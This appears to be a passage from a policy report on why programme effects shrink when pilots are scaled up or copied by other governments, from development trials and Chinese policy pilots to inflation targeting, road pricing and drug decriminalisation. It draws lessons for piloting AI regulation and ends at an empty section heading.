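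Nobody could have spotted this drop in the lender's records, which showed the programme's outputs, such as loans, but not its intended outcome, extra migration. The outputs looked fine. In 2018, as in 2008, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated. More than 90% of borrowers migrated in 2017, compared with just under two thirds in 2008, even though 2017 was the year the scheme achieved least. The researchers discovered the drop only because they had kept some villages without loans and surveyed those too.

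They also checked other explanations. Migration was no lower in villages without loans that were surrounded by villages with them, which suggests that migrants from villages with loans did not take jobs from their neighbours. Heavier rain in 2017 and 2018 made little difference as far as they could tell. The World Bank's *Implementing successful small interventions at a large scale is hard* points to looser eligibility rules, which let in households that did not need credit. This may have mattered in 2017, when the lender stopped requiring that a household had missed meals. The lender restored the requirement in 2018, but the effect was still about half that of the first pilot.

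Finally, the researchers reweighted the pilot's results to match the 2018 population, which was richer and better fed, using a method much like the one Pearl and Bareinboim describe. The calculation predicted an effect of 21.9 points, almost the same as in the pilot, but the actual effect was 12 points. The prediction failed because the officers were treating households differently, which data about the households would not have revealed. Such data would not have predicted the failure in the new districts either, because people there had much the same income, education and history of migration as people in the old ones. This should worry a government that chooses a model country because its data look similar.

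GiveWell withdrew its recommendation after the 2017 results, as it explained in *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. Evidence Action later closed the scheme, partly because of these results and partly because of trouble with its local partner. Evidence Action says in *Exited Programs* that the cost-effectiveness of such loans is still unclear.

### Jamaica's home visits

Jamaica has under three million people, and much larger countries have copied its best-known social experiment, which was successful. In Kingston in the mid-1980s, community health workers regularly visited the homes of 64 malnourished children under two and showed their carers how to play with them, using cheap toys and books. After two years, these children were 0.88 standard deviations ahead of similar children on a test of development. More than twenty years after the visits ended, they had more schooling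 and higher wages.

*70 to 700 to 70,000* (Araujo, Rubio-Codina and Schady, 2021) compares this trial with two of its copies. A Colombian pilot with about 720 children in 2010 and 2011 had an effect of between 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. Peru's national programme, Cuna Más, reached 67,000 children in 2015 and had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. The Peruvian figure is credible because the government drew lots to decide which districts would start first (Araujo, *Implementing Home Visiting At-Scale*).

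Missed visits explain some of the drop. In the World Bank's *Threats and opportunities in taking promising results to scale*, the economist David McKenzie calculates that families in Colombia received 79% of the planned visits on average, counting those who declined to take part, while families in Peru received 32%. If the benefit is proportional to the number of visits, a full set would have produced a gain of 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations in Colombia and about 0.31 in Peru. Missed visits could therefore account for the whole difference between those two countries, but not for much of the drop from Jamaica, since 79% of 0.88 is still about 0.70.

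Two of three other Jamaican trials of similar size found even larger effects, 0.94 and 1.1, while the third found a statistically insignificant 0.28, so luck in a small trial probably doesn't explain the rest. The Jamaican children were poorer and more malnourished than the Colombian ones, but that probably doesn't explain it either, because the visits also did much less in Bangladesh and India, where the children were at least as badly off. The remaining explanations are closer supervision in Jamaica and a test that happened to measure more of what the visits taught.

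Supervision became harder. Peru couldn't find enough people with the qualifications it wanted, so it lowered its requirements. Procurement was slow, so some visits began before the toys and manuals had arrived. The programme also had to meet yearly coverage targets, according to Apolitical, which quotes Marta Rubio-Codina as saying that when a government agency works at this scale, "you lose control of many elements". In Brazil, a government programme assigned the visits to community health workers who already had other duties. Ferro and Carneiro (2024), in *Impacts of Integrating Early Childhood with Health Services*, found that homes became slightly more stimulating but that the children developed no faster. They stress the workers' workload and supervision.

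The Jamaica home visiting program seems to have kept its effect in one larger copy. China REACH brought the visits to a poor region of western China, in a randomised trial with about 1,500 participants. *The Impacts of a Prototypical Home Visiting Program on Child Skills* (Zhou, Heckman and colleagues, 2022) reports substantial gains in language and cognitive, fine motor, and social-emotional skills. A companion paper, *Comparing China REACH and the Jamaica Home Visiting Program* (Zhou, Heckman and colleagues, 2022), finds that China REACH had effects comparable to Jamaica's at the same ages and cost about $500 per child.

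The Chinese programme asked for visitors with about as much education as the carers they visited, so it could recruit locally without having to lower its standards as Peru did. Its designers also kept the method that seems to produce the gains. An article on VoxEU attributes those gains mainly to how visitors interacted with carers and children, and reports that the most disadvantaged communities benefited most. Because the Chinese and Jamaican trials used different tests, the researchers used questions that the tests had in common to put the scores on the same scale. Doing the same for Peru might show that part of its apparent drop came from the tests.

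The Chinese trial shows that a programme can still work in a very different country and culture, which the results from Colombia and Peru alone would not suggest. However, the trial was far smaller than Peru's programme, though about twelve times as large as the Jamaican trial, and the foundation that ran it employed two of the evaluators. Nobody varied the recruitment rules or the supervision to see which of them protected the effect.

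### From services to rules for companies

Unlike all these programmes, AI rules restrict companies, which may resist. Families generally wanted the teachers, loans and visits. Mitchell and colleagues contrast tax collectors and environmental auditors, who enforce government rules on people who would rather not comply, with the Bangladeshi scheme, whose aims matched those of the households it was meant for. The loans lost most of their effect even though nobody tried to undermine them. An AI regulator may have the same trouble with its own staff and also face firms that hide their faults.

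Regulators have it easier in other ways. A third of the Peruvian families who were eligible for visits did not take them up, but a firm can't opt out of a law. Rules can also work on firms that are never inspected, if those firms expect an inspection, whereas a child gains nothing from a visit that doesn't happen. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator can deal with all of them without picking the easy cases. Duties on the thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI are more like the loans, because officials have to choose which ones to focus on.

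The lesson about implementers applies to AI rules with little change. Kenya's ministry did worse than the charity with the same contract in the same country, whereas a copied AI rule will usually have a new implementer and a new country at once. Singapore's government runs its own pilots, but a country that copies them will still be replacing one administration with another. Even within one country, a pilot run by a specialist AI institute is weak evidence about what an ordinary labour or health inspectorate would do with the same rule. The trial should use the body that will eventually have the job, with its normal staff and workload.

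Politics can undermine an AI rule as it undermined the teachers' contracts, by changing what people expect. Contract teachers had a reason to work hard only if they believed the contract would end. Likewise, a company will spend money on compliance only if it believes the penalties will still apply next year. If an industry association is fighting the national version of a rule and looks likely to win, firms may stop taking even the pilot seriously.

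The Bangladeshi targets have a close counterpart too. Suppose a regulator must complete 500 audits of AI products a year. Audits go fastest at firms with tidy records, so inspectors under pressure will go there first, even though most of those firms would have complied anyway. The annual report will then list 500 audits and a high pass rate, perhaps the same figures as in the pilot country, while the careless firms don't change. To find out whether the audits changed anything, the regulator would need to compare firms that were due for an audit with similar firms that were not.

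The size of the drop is much less likely to carry over. The Kenyan gain fell from 0.18 standard deviations to about zero when the ministry took over. The Bangladeshi effect fell from 22 points to 12, 4 or nothing, depending on the year and district, and Jamaica's fell by almost nine tenths in Peru and hardly at all in China. The drop therefore varies too much, even among services, to assume a standard figure. Most of these programmes also moved to administrations with little money and few trained staff, so a rule copied by Germany might lose much less of its effect than Jamaica's programme did in Peru, unless German companies are better at evading it. People remember the Kenyan and Bangladeshi trials partly because the results were so disappointing. Estimating the usual loss would require a large set of programmes chosen without regard to their results.

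## Large collections of trials and government pilots

Economists have assembled several collections of programme evaluations. Eva Vivalt founded AidGrade, which gathers evaluations of development programmes, and used its data to study how far their results generalise. Her 2020 paper, *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, drew on 635 papers with 15,024 estimates of the effects of 20 types of programme, according to Collins's summary in *Generalisability*.

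Vivalt paired a type of programme with an outcome it is meant to change, such as deworming with children's weight, and used existing results to predict what a similar study would find. For the median pair, the prediction has the right sign 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A prediction of the effect's size is likely to be off by about 249%.

As an example of an error that large, suppose a type of AI rule raises compliance by 4 percentage points on average, but its true effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points. A ministry that forecasts 4 points will typically be wrong by about 10 points, or 250% of the forecast. The rule will lower compliance in roughly one country in three.

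Sampling error explains little of the disagreement. Vivalt (2019), presenting the work before publication, attributed only 9% of the variation in results to it. Some programmes were also much more predictable than others. Past results correctly predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative at least 90% of the time for bed nets and malaria, for cash payments with conditions and school enrolment, and for text-message reminders and attendance. For most effects of microfinance and financial literacy training, they did only slightly better than chance. One possible reason is that a bed net stops mosquitoes anywhere, while the effect of a loan depends on what the borrower can do with it locally. If AI measures are similar, a software test for a known fault should be more likely to work in a new country than a duty that relies on managers' judgement.

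Effects were about 0.013 standard deviations smaller for every 100,000 extra observations in a study. Other things being equal, they were also 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations smaller in programmes that governments ran, a difference of more than a third of what the Kenyan charity's teachers achieved. In the published paper, government programmes still do worse than those run by academics and charities after allowing for sample size. This is a correlation, and governments may take on harder jobs. Average effects barely differed by region, except that they were higher in the Middle East and North Africa. As in the Kenyan trial, the implementer seems to matter more than the location.

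### Nudges in journals and in government

Vivalt's collection includes many studies that someone chose to write up, and people may be less inclined to write up failures. Measuring how much this matters requires a complete set of trials, including those that were never written up.

Two American government teams recorded every trial they ran, whatever the result. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both design nudges, such as reminder letters, which make small changes to how an organisation presents a choice without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The teams gave their records to DellaVigna and Linos, whose paper *RCTs to Scale* (2022) compared 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with a sample of trials from academic journals.

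The average nudge in the journal trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of a third. DellaVigna and Linos found an average of 1.4 points, an increase of 8%, in the government trials. This difference does not by itself show that nudges lose more than four fifths of their effect when governments use them on a large scale.

Most of that apparent loss comes from inflated estimates in the academic trials. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the median trial among the 26 they used had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more. In a trial of that size, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so a nudge that truly adds 2 points will look like a success only if chance more than doubles the estimate. Researchers and journals tend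 to drop trials that find no significant result, and the draft estimates that such trials had about a one in ten chance of being published. This publication bias is a form of the winner's curse. The government trials were much less prone to it, because their median treatment group had about 10,000 people and the teams kept all their results.

In the published paper, publication bias accounts for about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often met people face to face or redesigned the choices people faced, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. This split is uncertain. In the draft, publication bias could explain the whole gap, and the corrected estimate for the academic nudges was 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Both versions leave little of the gap to be explained by scale-up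 decay in the strict sense, but neither could measure that decay directly because the government teams were not repeating the academics' nudges.

The two explanations call for different responses from a government that wants to copy a measure. If the effect weakens because the ministry has too few trained staff, hiring more may restore it, but more administrative capacity won't bring the effect up to the published estimate if that estimate was too high from the start.

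Knowing the published studies can lead people to overestimate how well nudges work. DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the government trials, and the median prediction was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure. Professional nudge designers came much closer, predicting just under 2.

Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, added more academic trials, left out government ones without public reports, and corrected errors in the data. Among the resulting 123 trials, the academic ones still had effects 5.7 points larger on average. They say two further explanations help account for the gap, even after allowing for publication bias and the type of nudge.

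Nudges work better on people who already half intend to act. A reminder helps somebody who meant to get vaccinated and forgot, but does little for somebody who doesn't want the vaccine. In two California trials of messages about COVID-19 vaccination, with more than 330,000 participants in total, the messages had less effect on people who had not had a recent flu jab.

A narrow measure of success can also count people who only changed where or when they acted. In the first Californian trial, reminders from a hospital group raised vaccinations at its own sites by 2.8 points within four weeks. When the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in the state, the effect was 1.0 point after four weeks and 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero, after eight. Most of the people who responded would have been vaccinated anyway, somewhere else or a little later.

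Both problems could affect AI pilots, especially pilots of voluntary guidance, which firms can ignore as patients can ignore a text message. Firms that sign up for a voluntary testing scheme probably already meant to test their products. And if a ministry opens a portal for AI incidents, it may receive hundreds of reports from hospitals that used to phone the health regulator. The portal would appear successful even though the government as a whole had learnt of no more failures than before.

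### China's policy pilots

Nudges are small policies, and their designers can usually choose participants at random. Governments pilot larger reforms in whole cities or provinces, and someone has to choose which ones. China has done this more systematically than almost any other country. A central ministry names "experimentation points", the places that will try a policy first, and the government extends the policy nationwide if the trial goes well.

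*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identifies 633 policy pilots between 1980 and 2020, using 19,812 government documents. The pilots lasted a little over two years on average, and about 54% became national policy. Those that failed mostly stopped spreading without any announcement.

China's main planning agency says pilot sites should be "fairly representative", but in 80.7% of the pilots, the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. The carbon-trading pilot that began in 2011, for example, took place in Beijing, Shanghai, three other big cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of the country. It became national policy in 2021 after a single round of piloting.

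Starting in rich places can be reasonable when a policy is complicated, because officials there tend to be better and can give it a fair trial. But pilots that involved only one ministry were, if anything, slightly more skewed toward rich places than those that needed several to cooperate. The skew was also larger when the government had not already planned a national rollout, which is when it had most to learn from typical sites.

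Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful pilot were 22% more likely to be promoted, while a failed pilot brought no such benefit. Cities joined more pilots when their leaders were at a career stage when promotion was likely. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 29% more pilots. Even so, the sites that ministries assigned were more typical of the country than those in pilots that took volunteers.

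Once a pilot had begun, local leaders spent more to make it succeed. Wang and Yang compared a county's spending in the area under trial, such as agriculture, with its other spending in the same year and with other counties' agricultural spending. Each pilot raised the relevant spending by about 5%, and by more where leaders had better prospects of promotion. When a policy went national, the counties that now had to adopt it did not spend more, so the policy lacked the extra money that had helped it in the trial.

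### Why Beijing overrated some pilots

Running pilots in rich cities with ambitious mayors need not have misled the central government if it had discounted the results accordingly. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang needed cases where a site had done well for reasons unrelated to the policy.

Wang and Yang found one kind of windfall in land sales. In the 2000s, county governments earned much of their income from fees for converting farmland to other uses. A county's fees in a given year depended partly on how much of its land was flat enough to build on, and partly on national interest rates, which affect demand for property. When rates moved, counties with plenty of flat land gained or lost more than hilly ones. Wang and Yang used only the revenue changes caused by this combination, so that they would not mistake luck for good management. If such a windfall doubled a pilot county's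 land revenue in a year, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

Wang and Yang also studied changes of leader after a pilot had begun. They used each leader's age, rank and time in office to estimate the chance of promotion, as a measure of how much the leader stood to gain from a success. When the new leader's incentive was one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the pilot had no similar effect, so it is unlikely that the result arose because cities with frequent changes hosted better policies.

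Beijing took only 54% of the pilots national, and neither effect is enormous compared with that rate. But a perfectly careful government would have ignored both the windfalls and the new leaders. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), concludes that the central government was "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results. Pilots in unusually rich places were also more likely to go national, but this is weaker evidence, because ministries might have placed their most promising policies there.

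The choice of pilot sites affected which counties benefited when a policy went national. Counties outside the pilot grew faster if they resembled the pilot sites in income and public finances, or if their leaders had similar career incentives. On average, a policy's effect on local growth fell by 74% after the pilot stage, or by 85% once Wang and Yang accounted for the choice of sites and the leaders' incentives.

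A reform of county finances looked better in its early rounds than it would have been nationwide, because the first counties to try it were much richer than average. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties, bypassing the cities in between, and more than 1,100 counties tried it between 2003 and 2013. The first counties benefited, but later rounds reached poorer counties, whose economies did worse under the reform. The few poor counties in the early rounds had also suffered, so timing doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The government never extended the reform nationwide, though the first two years of results, taken alone, would have been a good reason to recommend it.

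Chinese officials also promote their own policies. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. They found that other cities' adoption of a local policy fell by about 40% as soon as the politician who created it left office, even though the policy itself hadn't changed. Copying policies without adapting them also caused problems. After 2013, local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and industrial policies from the centre suited local industry 18 to 22% less well. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to.

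### How officials elsewhere read evidence

Officials outside China make similar mistakes, though the measured ones are smaller. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) describes experiments in which 400 people, including government officials, development staff and researchers, guessed a programme's effect, saw results from real studies and then guessed again. They responded more to good news than to bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. Together, these two biases would lead policymakers to overestimate a programme's effect by 10%. The ranges in which participants thought the true effect lay were also 31% narrower than the evidence justified, and researchers did no better than officials.

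In another experiment, 156 officials and development staff chose between programmes backed by different kinds of evidence. They would accept an estimated effect 6.7 percentage points smaller if the study came from their own country instead of another part of the world, and 4.8 points smaller if it was a proper experiment. This suggests that officials do discount foreign results, which should stop them from adopting some programmes that would not work at home. The experiment did not test whether they also consider who ran the programme, although Vivalt's own data suggest that the implementer matters more than the region. A French official might be too sceptical of an Asian pilot run by an ordinary inspectorate, and too trusting of a Danish one that relied on a specialist team.

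### Pilots in ordinary places

Skewed sites are not inevitable. Wang and Yang cite a study of American states by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, which found little sign that the states that lead on new policies are unusually well off. They also cite work by Michael Gechter and Rachael Meager, which found limited bias from the choice of sites in trials of microcredit and conditional cash payments run by two research organisations, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action. However, they note that Hunt Allcott found site selection bias in the energy-saving programmes of an American company, Opower. In China, the skew has shrunk somewhat over the years.

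The difference may lie in what the host of a pilot stands to gain. An American state legislature usually passes a law because it wants the law, and the governor isn't promoted if other states copy it. A Chinese mayor running a pilot has superiors to impress. Small countries that test AI rules resemble both. Singapore, for example, has to live with its own rules, and its ministers have no superiors to reward them for a successful pilot, but it also wants its standards to spread, so it has reason to impress other countries. Small-country pilots seem closer to American state laws when they test a measure the country badly needs at home, and closer to Chinese pilots when they are showcases designed mainly for export.

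### The error to expect from a volunteer

The governments in Wong's proposed incident-reporting pilot would also be volunteers. Those most likely to join already have officials who understand AI and companies willing to talk to them. They will probably assign good people to the work, at least while other countries are watching. Both tendencies would improve the pilot's results, so the measure would probably do less for a government that stayed out than it did for the participants. The main exception is a measure that becomes more useful as more governments join, such as pooling incident reports.

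The available figures vary too widely to set a standard reduction for pilot results. The imaginary audit duty raised compliance by 33 points in its pilot country. If that effect shrank as much as the effects of Chinese policies did after the pilot stage, about 9 points would remain. If the ratio between government and academic nudges applied, 5 would remain. The Jamaican home visits kept nearly all of their effect in western China, and at that rate the audit duty would still raise compliance by close to 33 points.

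These figures also measure different things. The nudge comparison mostly reflects publication bias, so a government that has already corrected the 33 points for the winner's curse would be correcting for much the same error twice if it also applied the nudge ratio. The ratio hardly applies to a country that publishes the results of every pilot it runs. The Chinese figure is about economic growth, in a system that rewards local leaders for success and moves policies from rich places to poorer ones, a difference in wealth that doesn't arise when a rule passes between two rich countries.

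Even a perfect estimate of the average loss would be of limited use to a single country. Results in Vivalt's data vary so much around the average that a forecast corrected for the usual bias would still be far off. A discount also shrinks the predicted effect without changing its sign, but the effect of the finance reform did change sign in China's poorer counties. Officials there who took 74% off the result would have expected a small gain from a policy that made their county worse off. They would have needed to know that the reform had been tried mainly on rich counties and that their own was poor.

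## Past policies that larger or different places copied from small states

An average over hundreds of trials leaves out details a government needs before it copies a policy, such as which parts other governments dropped and what happened afterwards. Four policies from small states have long enough histories to supply some of these details. Inflation targeting and contract-based public management came from New Zealand, road pricing from Singapore, and drug decriminalisation from Portugal, which only just counts as small with slightly more than ten million people. Some of the copies were in much larger countries. Mongolia and Oregon have fewer people than the countries they copied, so a larger population can't explain the problems they had.

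### Inflation targeting

Prices in New Zealand rose by roughly 10 to 15% a year for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Governments tightened monetary policy several times, but gave up when output and jobs began to suffer. A 1989 law took the decision away from them. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (McDermott and Williams, 2018) describes the law's four main features: the central bank could set policy without asking ministers, it had to explain its decisions in public, price stability was its only goal, and the governor alone was responsible for achieving it. The governor and the finance minister signed a public agreement with a numerical target, at first inflation of 0 to 2%. The minister told the governor, Don Brash, that the agreement was with him and not the bank because the government could fire him but couldn't fire the whole bank.

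Canada, Britain, Australia and Sweden soon followed New Zealand in adopting inflation targets, and *Just Do IT?* (Duncan, Martínez García and Toledo, 2024) counts more than forty adopters. They all copied the published target, but many left out other parts. British ministers kept setting interest rates until 1997, five years after they announced a target, and most large countries gave the decision to a committee rather than the governor alone. New Zealand also changed its own 1989 design. Its central bank found that it could keep inflation within the original, narrower range only by making the rest of the economy less stable. A new government widened the target to 0 to 3% in 1996, and a committee took over from the governor in 2019.

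Inflation usually fell after a country adopted a target. Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani (2023), in *Macro Effects of Formal Adoption of Inflation Targeting*, give averages for the three years before and after:

| Country | Year of adoption | Inflation before (%) | Inflation after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1989 | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| Canada | 1991 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Britain | 1992 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Brazil | 1999 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
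| Indonesia | 2005 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| India | 2016 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

Inflation fell in all 11 countries that adopted targets before 2000, but in only half of the 22 that did so later.

Economists disagree about how much of the fall in inflation the targets caused. *Part IV. New Zealand* (1997), a chapter in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York journal, points out that New Zealand had brought inflation down most of the way before it adopted its target. Inflation was also falling almost everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who noted that the world average dropped from 30% to 4% between 1992 and 2003 and thought that globalisation partly caused the drop.

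In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, Ball and Sheridan (2004) compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Average inflation fell from 5.8% to 1.9% in the first group and from 3.7% to just under 2% in the second, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. But the countries with targets started with higher inflation, and unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway because part of its cause is temporary, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The targets therefore may not have caused the larger fall.

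When they allowed for each country's starting point, their estimate was:

change in inflation = 1.12 − 0.78 × starting inflation − 0.55 × T

Here T is 1 for a country with a target and 0 for a country without one. If inflation started at 5.8%, it would be expected to fall by about 3.4 points without a target and by just under 4 points with one. The 0.55-point difference is not statistically significant.

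Bhalla and colleagues repeated this exercise with data up to 2019. In 101 emerging and developing economies, inflation targets seemed to lower inflation by 4.75 points. When the researchers allowed for starting inflation, the estimate shrank to 0.78 points, again not significant. They acknowledge that the economist Petra Geraats has shown the method can give a biased answer unless inflation behaves the same way in countries with and without targets.

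Another method suggests that targets helped more, at least in some countries. Researchers compare each adopter's inflation after adoption with that of a stand-in, a weighted mix of countries without targets whose inflation had previously followed a similar path. Bhalla and colleagues found that inflation was lower than in the stand-in in eight of 23 countries. The difference was statistically significant in three of them, Colombia, Mexico and Poland, although Bhalla, Bhasin and Loungani's later column, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, puts that number at six. Duncan and colleagues found significant reductions in about a third of the countries they studied. They also argue that the level of inflation is the wrong test, because many governments adopted targets to keep inflation stable after it had already fallen. Nearly half of their countries kept inflation substantially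 closer to the target than their stand-ins did.

Many countries have adopted inflation targeting. It seems to have worked in some larger ones, including Mexico and Poland, but its effect was probably much smaller than it appears in the raw figures. AI rules could get too much credit in the same way. If a government introduces a rule after an unusually bad year for AI incidents, the next year will probably be better whether or not the rule works.

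### Contract-based public management

At around the same time, New Zealand passed laws in 1986, 1988 and 1989 that turned state businesses into companies and put the heads of government departments on fixed-term contracts. Each minister agreed with a department what it would produce that year, such as a number of inspections, and how much that would cost. The head of the department could then hire, pay and organise staff more or less freely, and was accountable for the results.

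The core civil service shrank by more than half in about a decade, mostly because the state businesses left it. The government's budget went into surplus in 1994 after years of deficits. It is hard to tell how much the contracts contributed, because the government was also cutting spending and deregulating the economy. Still, most of the reforms lasted. Twenty years later, Policy Quarterly's *After the Reforms* noted that rich and poor countries had copied many of them to some degree.

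Bale and Dale (1998), in *Public Sector Reform in New Zealand and Its Relevance to Developing Countries*, warned against both copying the reforms uncritically and dismissing them because New Zealand was a special case. Schick (1998), in *Why Most Developing Countries Should Not Try New Zealand's Reforms*, was more pessimistic. Allen Schick, an American expert on government budgeting, had reviewed the reforms for New Zealand's government two years earlier. He did not oppose the reforms themselves, but argued that they depended on formal rules that people followed, which many developing countries lacked.

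In a country with reliable courts and markets, people are used to writing down what they expect from each other, checking whether they got it, and acting if they didn't. Where most business is informal, people rely more on personal ties and unwritten deals, and government often does too. A ministry's spending may bear little relation to its official budget, and jobs may go to relatives despite the rules on appointments. A performance contract achieves little there because neither side expects anyone to enforce it.

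Copying a policy can also do harm. New Zealand could safely relax its detailed controls on money and staff because its officials had spent decades learning to obey them. A government that relaxes controls before they have worked gives dishonest managers more freedom to steal. Schick therefore wanted developing countries to build rule-based government and stronger markets before they considered giving managers more discretion.

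Mongolia, which had about 2.4 million people and had been a one-party state in the Soviet orbit until 1990, went ahead anyway. Its parliament passed the *Public Sector Management and Finance Act* (2002), which, according to the Centre for Public Impact, gave the public sector a legal basis for performance contracts and a new kind of budgeting. But the law could not give ministries reliable accounts or managers who knew how to use them. The Asian Development Bank, which supported the reforms, drew much the same lesson as Schick. Its *Second Phase of the Governance Reform Program* advises governments to match the scope and speed of reform to their institutions' capacity, and to get basic financial management working in each ministry before trying budget systems designed for rich countries. Mongolia replaced the law's budget rules with a new act in 2011.

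Mongolia's difficulties don't prove Schick right about most developing countries, and a slower timetable might have worked better there. Neither Mongolia nor New Zealand has an agreed figure for how much the contracts improved public services, so this comparison relies more on expert judgement than the others do. But Schick's argument applies to any AI rule that sets a goal for companies and lets them decide how to meet it. Such a rule gives companies the kind of freedom New Zealand gave its managers, and a regulator that can't check the results has little to replace detailed controls with.

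### Road pricing

In June 1975 Singapore began to charge most drivers S$3 a day to enter the city centre during the morning rush hour. Wardens checked paper permits on windscreens, and cars carrying at least four people entered free. Economists had proposed such charges in the 1950s, and a British government panel had judged them workable in 1964, but Singapore was the first to show that a city could run them in practice.

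| City | Start | Initial charge for a car | Change in traffic entering or crossing the zone's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1975 | S$3 a day, mornings only | About −45% |
| London | 2003 | £5 a day | About −18% |
| Stockholm | 2006 | 10 to 20 kronor per crossing | About −22% |
| New York | 2025 | $9 a day | About −11% |

Singapore's planners aimed for a reduction of 25 to 30%, so the charge was probably higher than it needed to be. Some drivers switched to roads around the zone or travelled just before the charge began. The government also raised parking fees in the centre, and from 1990 it limited the number of cars on the island. In 1998 it replaced the permits with electronic gantries whose charges vary by time and place.

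The cities that copied Singapore's road charge left out its limit on car ownership, and London's charge at first did not vary with the time of day. All the copies cut traffic, though by less than Singapore's scheme did, including those in London and New York, which are larger cities in much larger countries.

London's congestion charge reduced traffic, but journeys did not stay faster. Delays in the charging zone fell by about 30% in the first year but were back to their old level by 2007, even though about 16% fewer vehicles were entering than before the charge. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, blamed roadworks and changes that had given more road space to buses and pedestrians. Critics saw the return of delays as evidence that the charge had failed.

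Stockholm has fewer people than Singapore, so its result doesn't show whether the policy works in larger places, but it has the best evidence that the charge caused the fall in traffic. The city extended its bus services in August 2005, months before the charges began, and car traffic hardly changed. Charges applied from January to the end of July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the traffic came back when the charges stopped, and it fell again when they returned permanently in August 2007. A general trend, such as rising petrol prices, would not have started and stopped on those dates.

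The trial also changed people's minds. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but in September 2006, after the seven-month trial, about 53% of the city's voters supported it. Several suburbs held their own votes and mostly rejected it, perhaps because their residents would pay more of the charges.

New York had no such trial, and its scheme nearly failed for political reasons. The governor suspended it in June 2024, weeks before drivers were due to start paying $15, and revived it that autumn at $9. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval in 2025, but a judge intervened. The charge still reduced traffic once it began, so the harder part in cities like New York seems to be getting a charge adopted.

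### Drug decriminalisation

Since July 2001 Portugal has treated possession of up to about ten days' supply of any drug as an administrative offence instead of a crime. The police still confiscate the drugs and send the person to a local "dissuasion commission", a panel with legal, health and social work expertise. The commission usually takes no further action against occasional users. It can steer people who are dependent into treatment, and can impose penalties such as fines or a ban from certain places. Portugal was also expanding its treatment services, and the number of people in treatment rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to 38,000 in 2008.

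New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell from around a thousand a year to fewer than 20 by the late 2010s. Overdose deaths also fell, and although they later rose, they have stayed low for western Europe. Researchers disagree about how much the change in the law contributed. Clean-needle programmes had begun in 1993, treatment was growing before 2001, and the courts had seldom jailed anyone just for possession. The law may have helped mainly by making people less afraid to seek treatment.

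Oregon has just over four million people, well under half as many as Portugal. In November 2020, 58% of its voters approved Measure 110, which ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs from February 2021. Police could instead issue a $100 ticket, which the state would cancel if the person called a hotline for a health screening. The measure also set aside hundreds of millions of dollars of cannabis tax revenue for treatment and other services.

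Oregon copied the lighter penalty and promised the treatment, but it left out the commission that connected them. In Portugal, a person caught with drugs had to appear before people who could arrange treatment and had some authority over them. In Oregon, the person could choose whether to call a hotline, and those who neither called nor paid the fine faced little consequence. State auditors found that only about 1% of those ticketed in the first year sought help through the hotline. Oregon also had one of the weakest treatment systems in the United States, and most of the new money did not reach providers until 2022.

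Deaths from accidental opioid overdoses in Oregon rose from 280 in 2019 to about 950 in 2022. Portugal, with more than twice the population, had about 70 overdose deaths of all kinds in 2022. In 2024 Oregon's legislature made drug possession a crime again.

Opponents of Measure 110 blamed it for the deaths, but fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, was taking over Oregon's drug supply at almost the same time. Fentanyl had spread through the eastern states years earlier, and deaths had soared there without decriminalisation. *Does drug decriminalization increase unintentional drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2023) compared Oregon with a composite of other states and estimated that the measure caused 182 extra deaths in 2021, a 23% increase. *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose in Oregon and Washington* (Joshi et al., 2023) used a similar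 method and found no clear effect in the first year.

*Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, by Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024), may explain part of this disagreement. They used police drug seizures to measure when fentanyl reached each state. Decriminalisation seemed to increase deaths until they adjusted for fentanyl's arrival, and then they found no association. The adjusted comparison is more convincing, because a stand-in for Oregon made from states that fentanyl had reached earlier, or had not yet reached, would not show the effect fentanyl was about to have in Oregon. But it can't rule out a small effect of decriminalisation in either direction.

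The hotline's failure is much easier to explain. Fentanyl made addiction more dangerous, but it does not explain why hardly anyone with a ticket called. Supporters can reasonably say that Oregon never tested the Portuguese system. That should be little reassurance to a government that wants to copy a foreign rule, because Oregon's voters had heard a great deal about Portugal and still approved a law without the part that put people in contact with treatment.

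### Transplanted law

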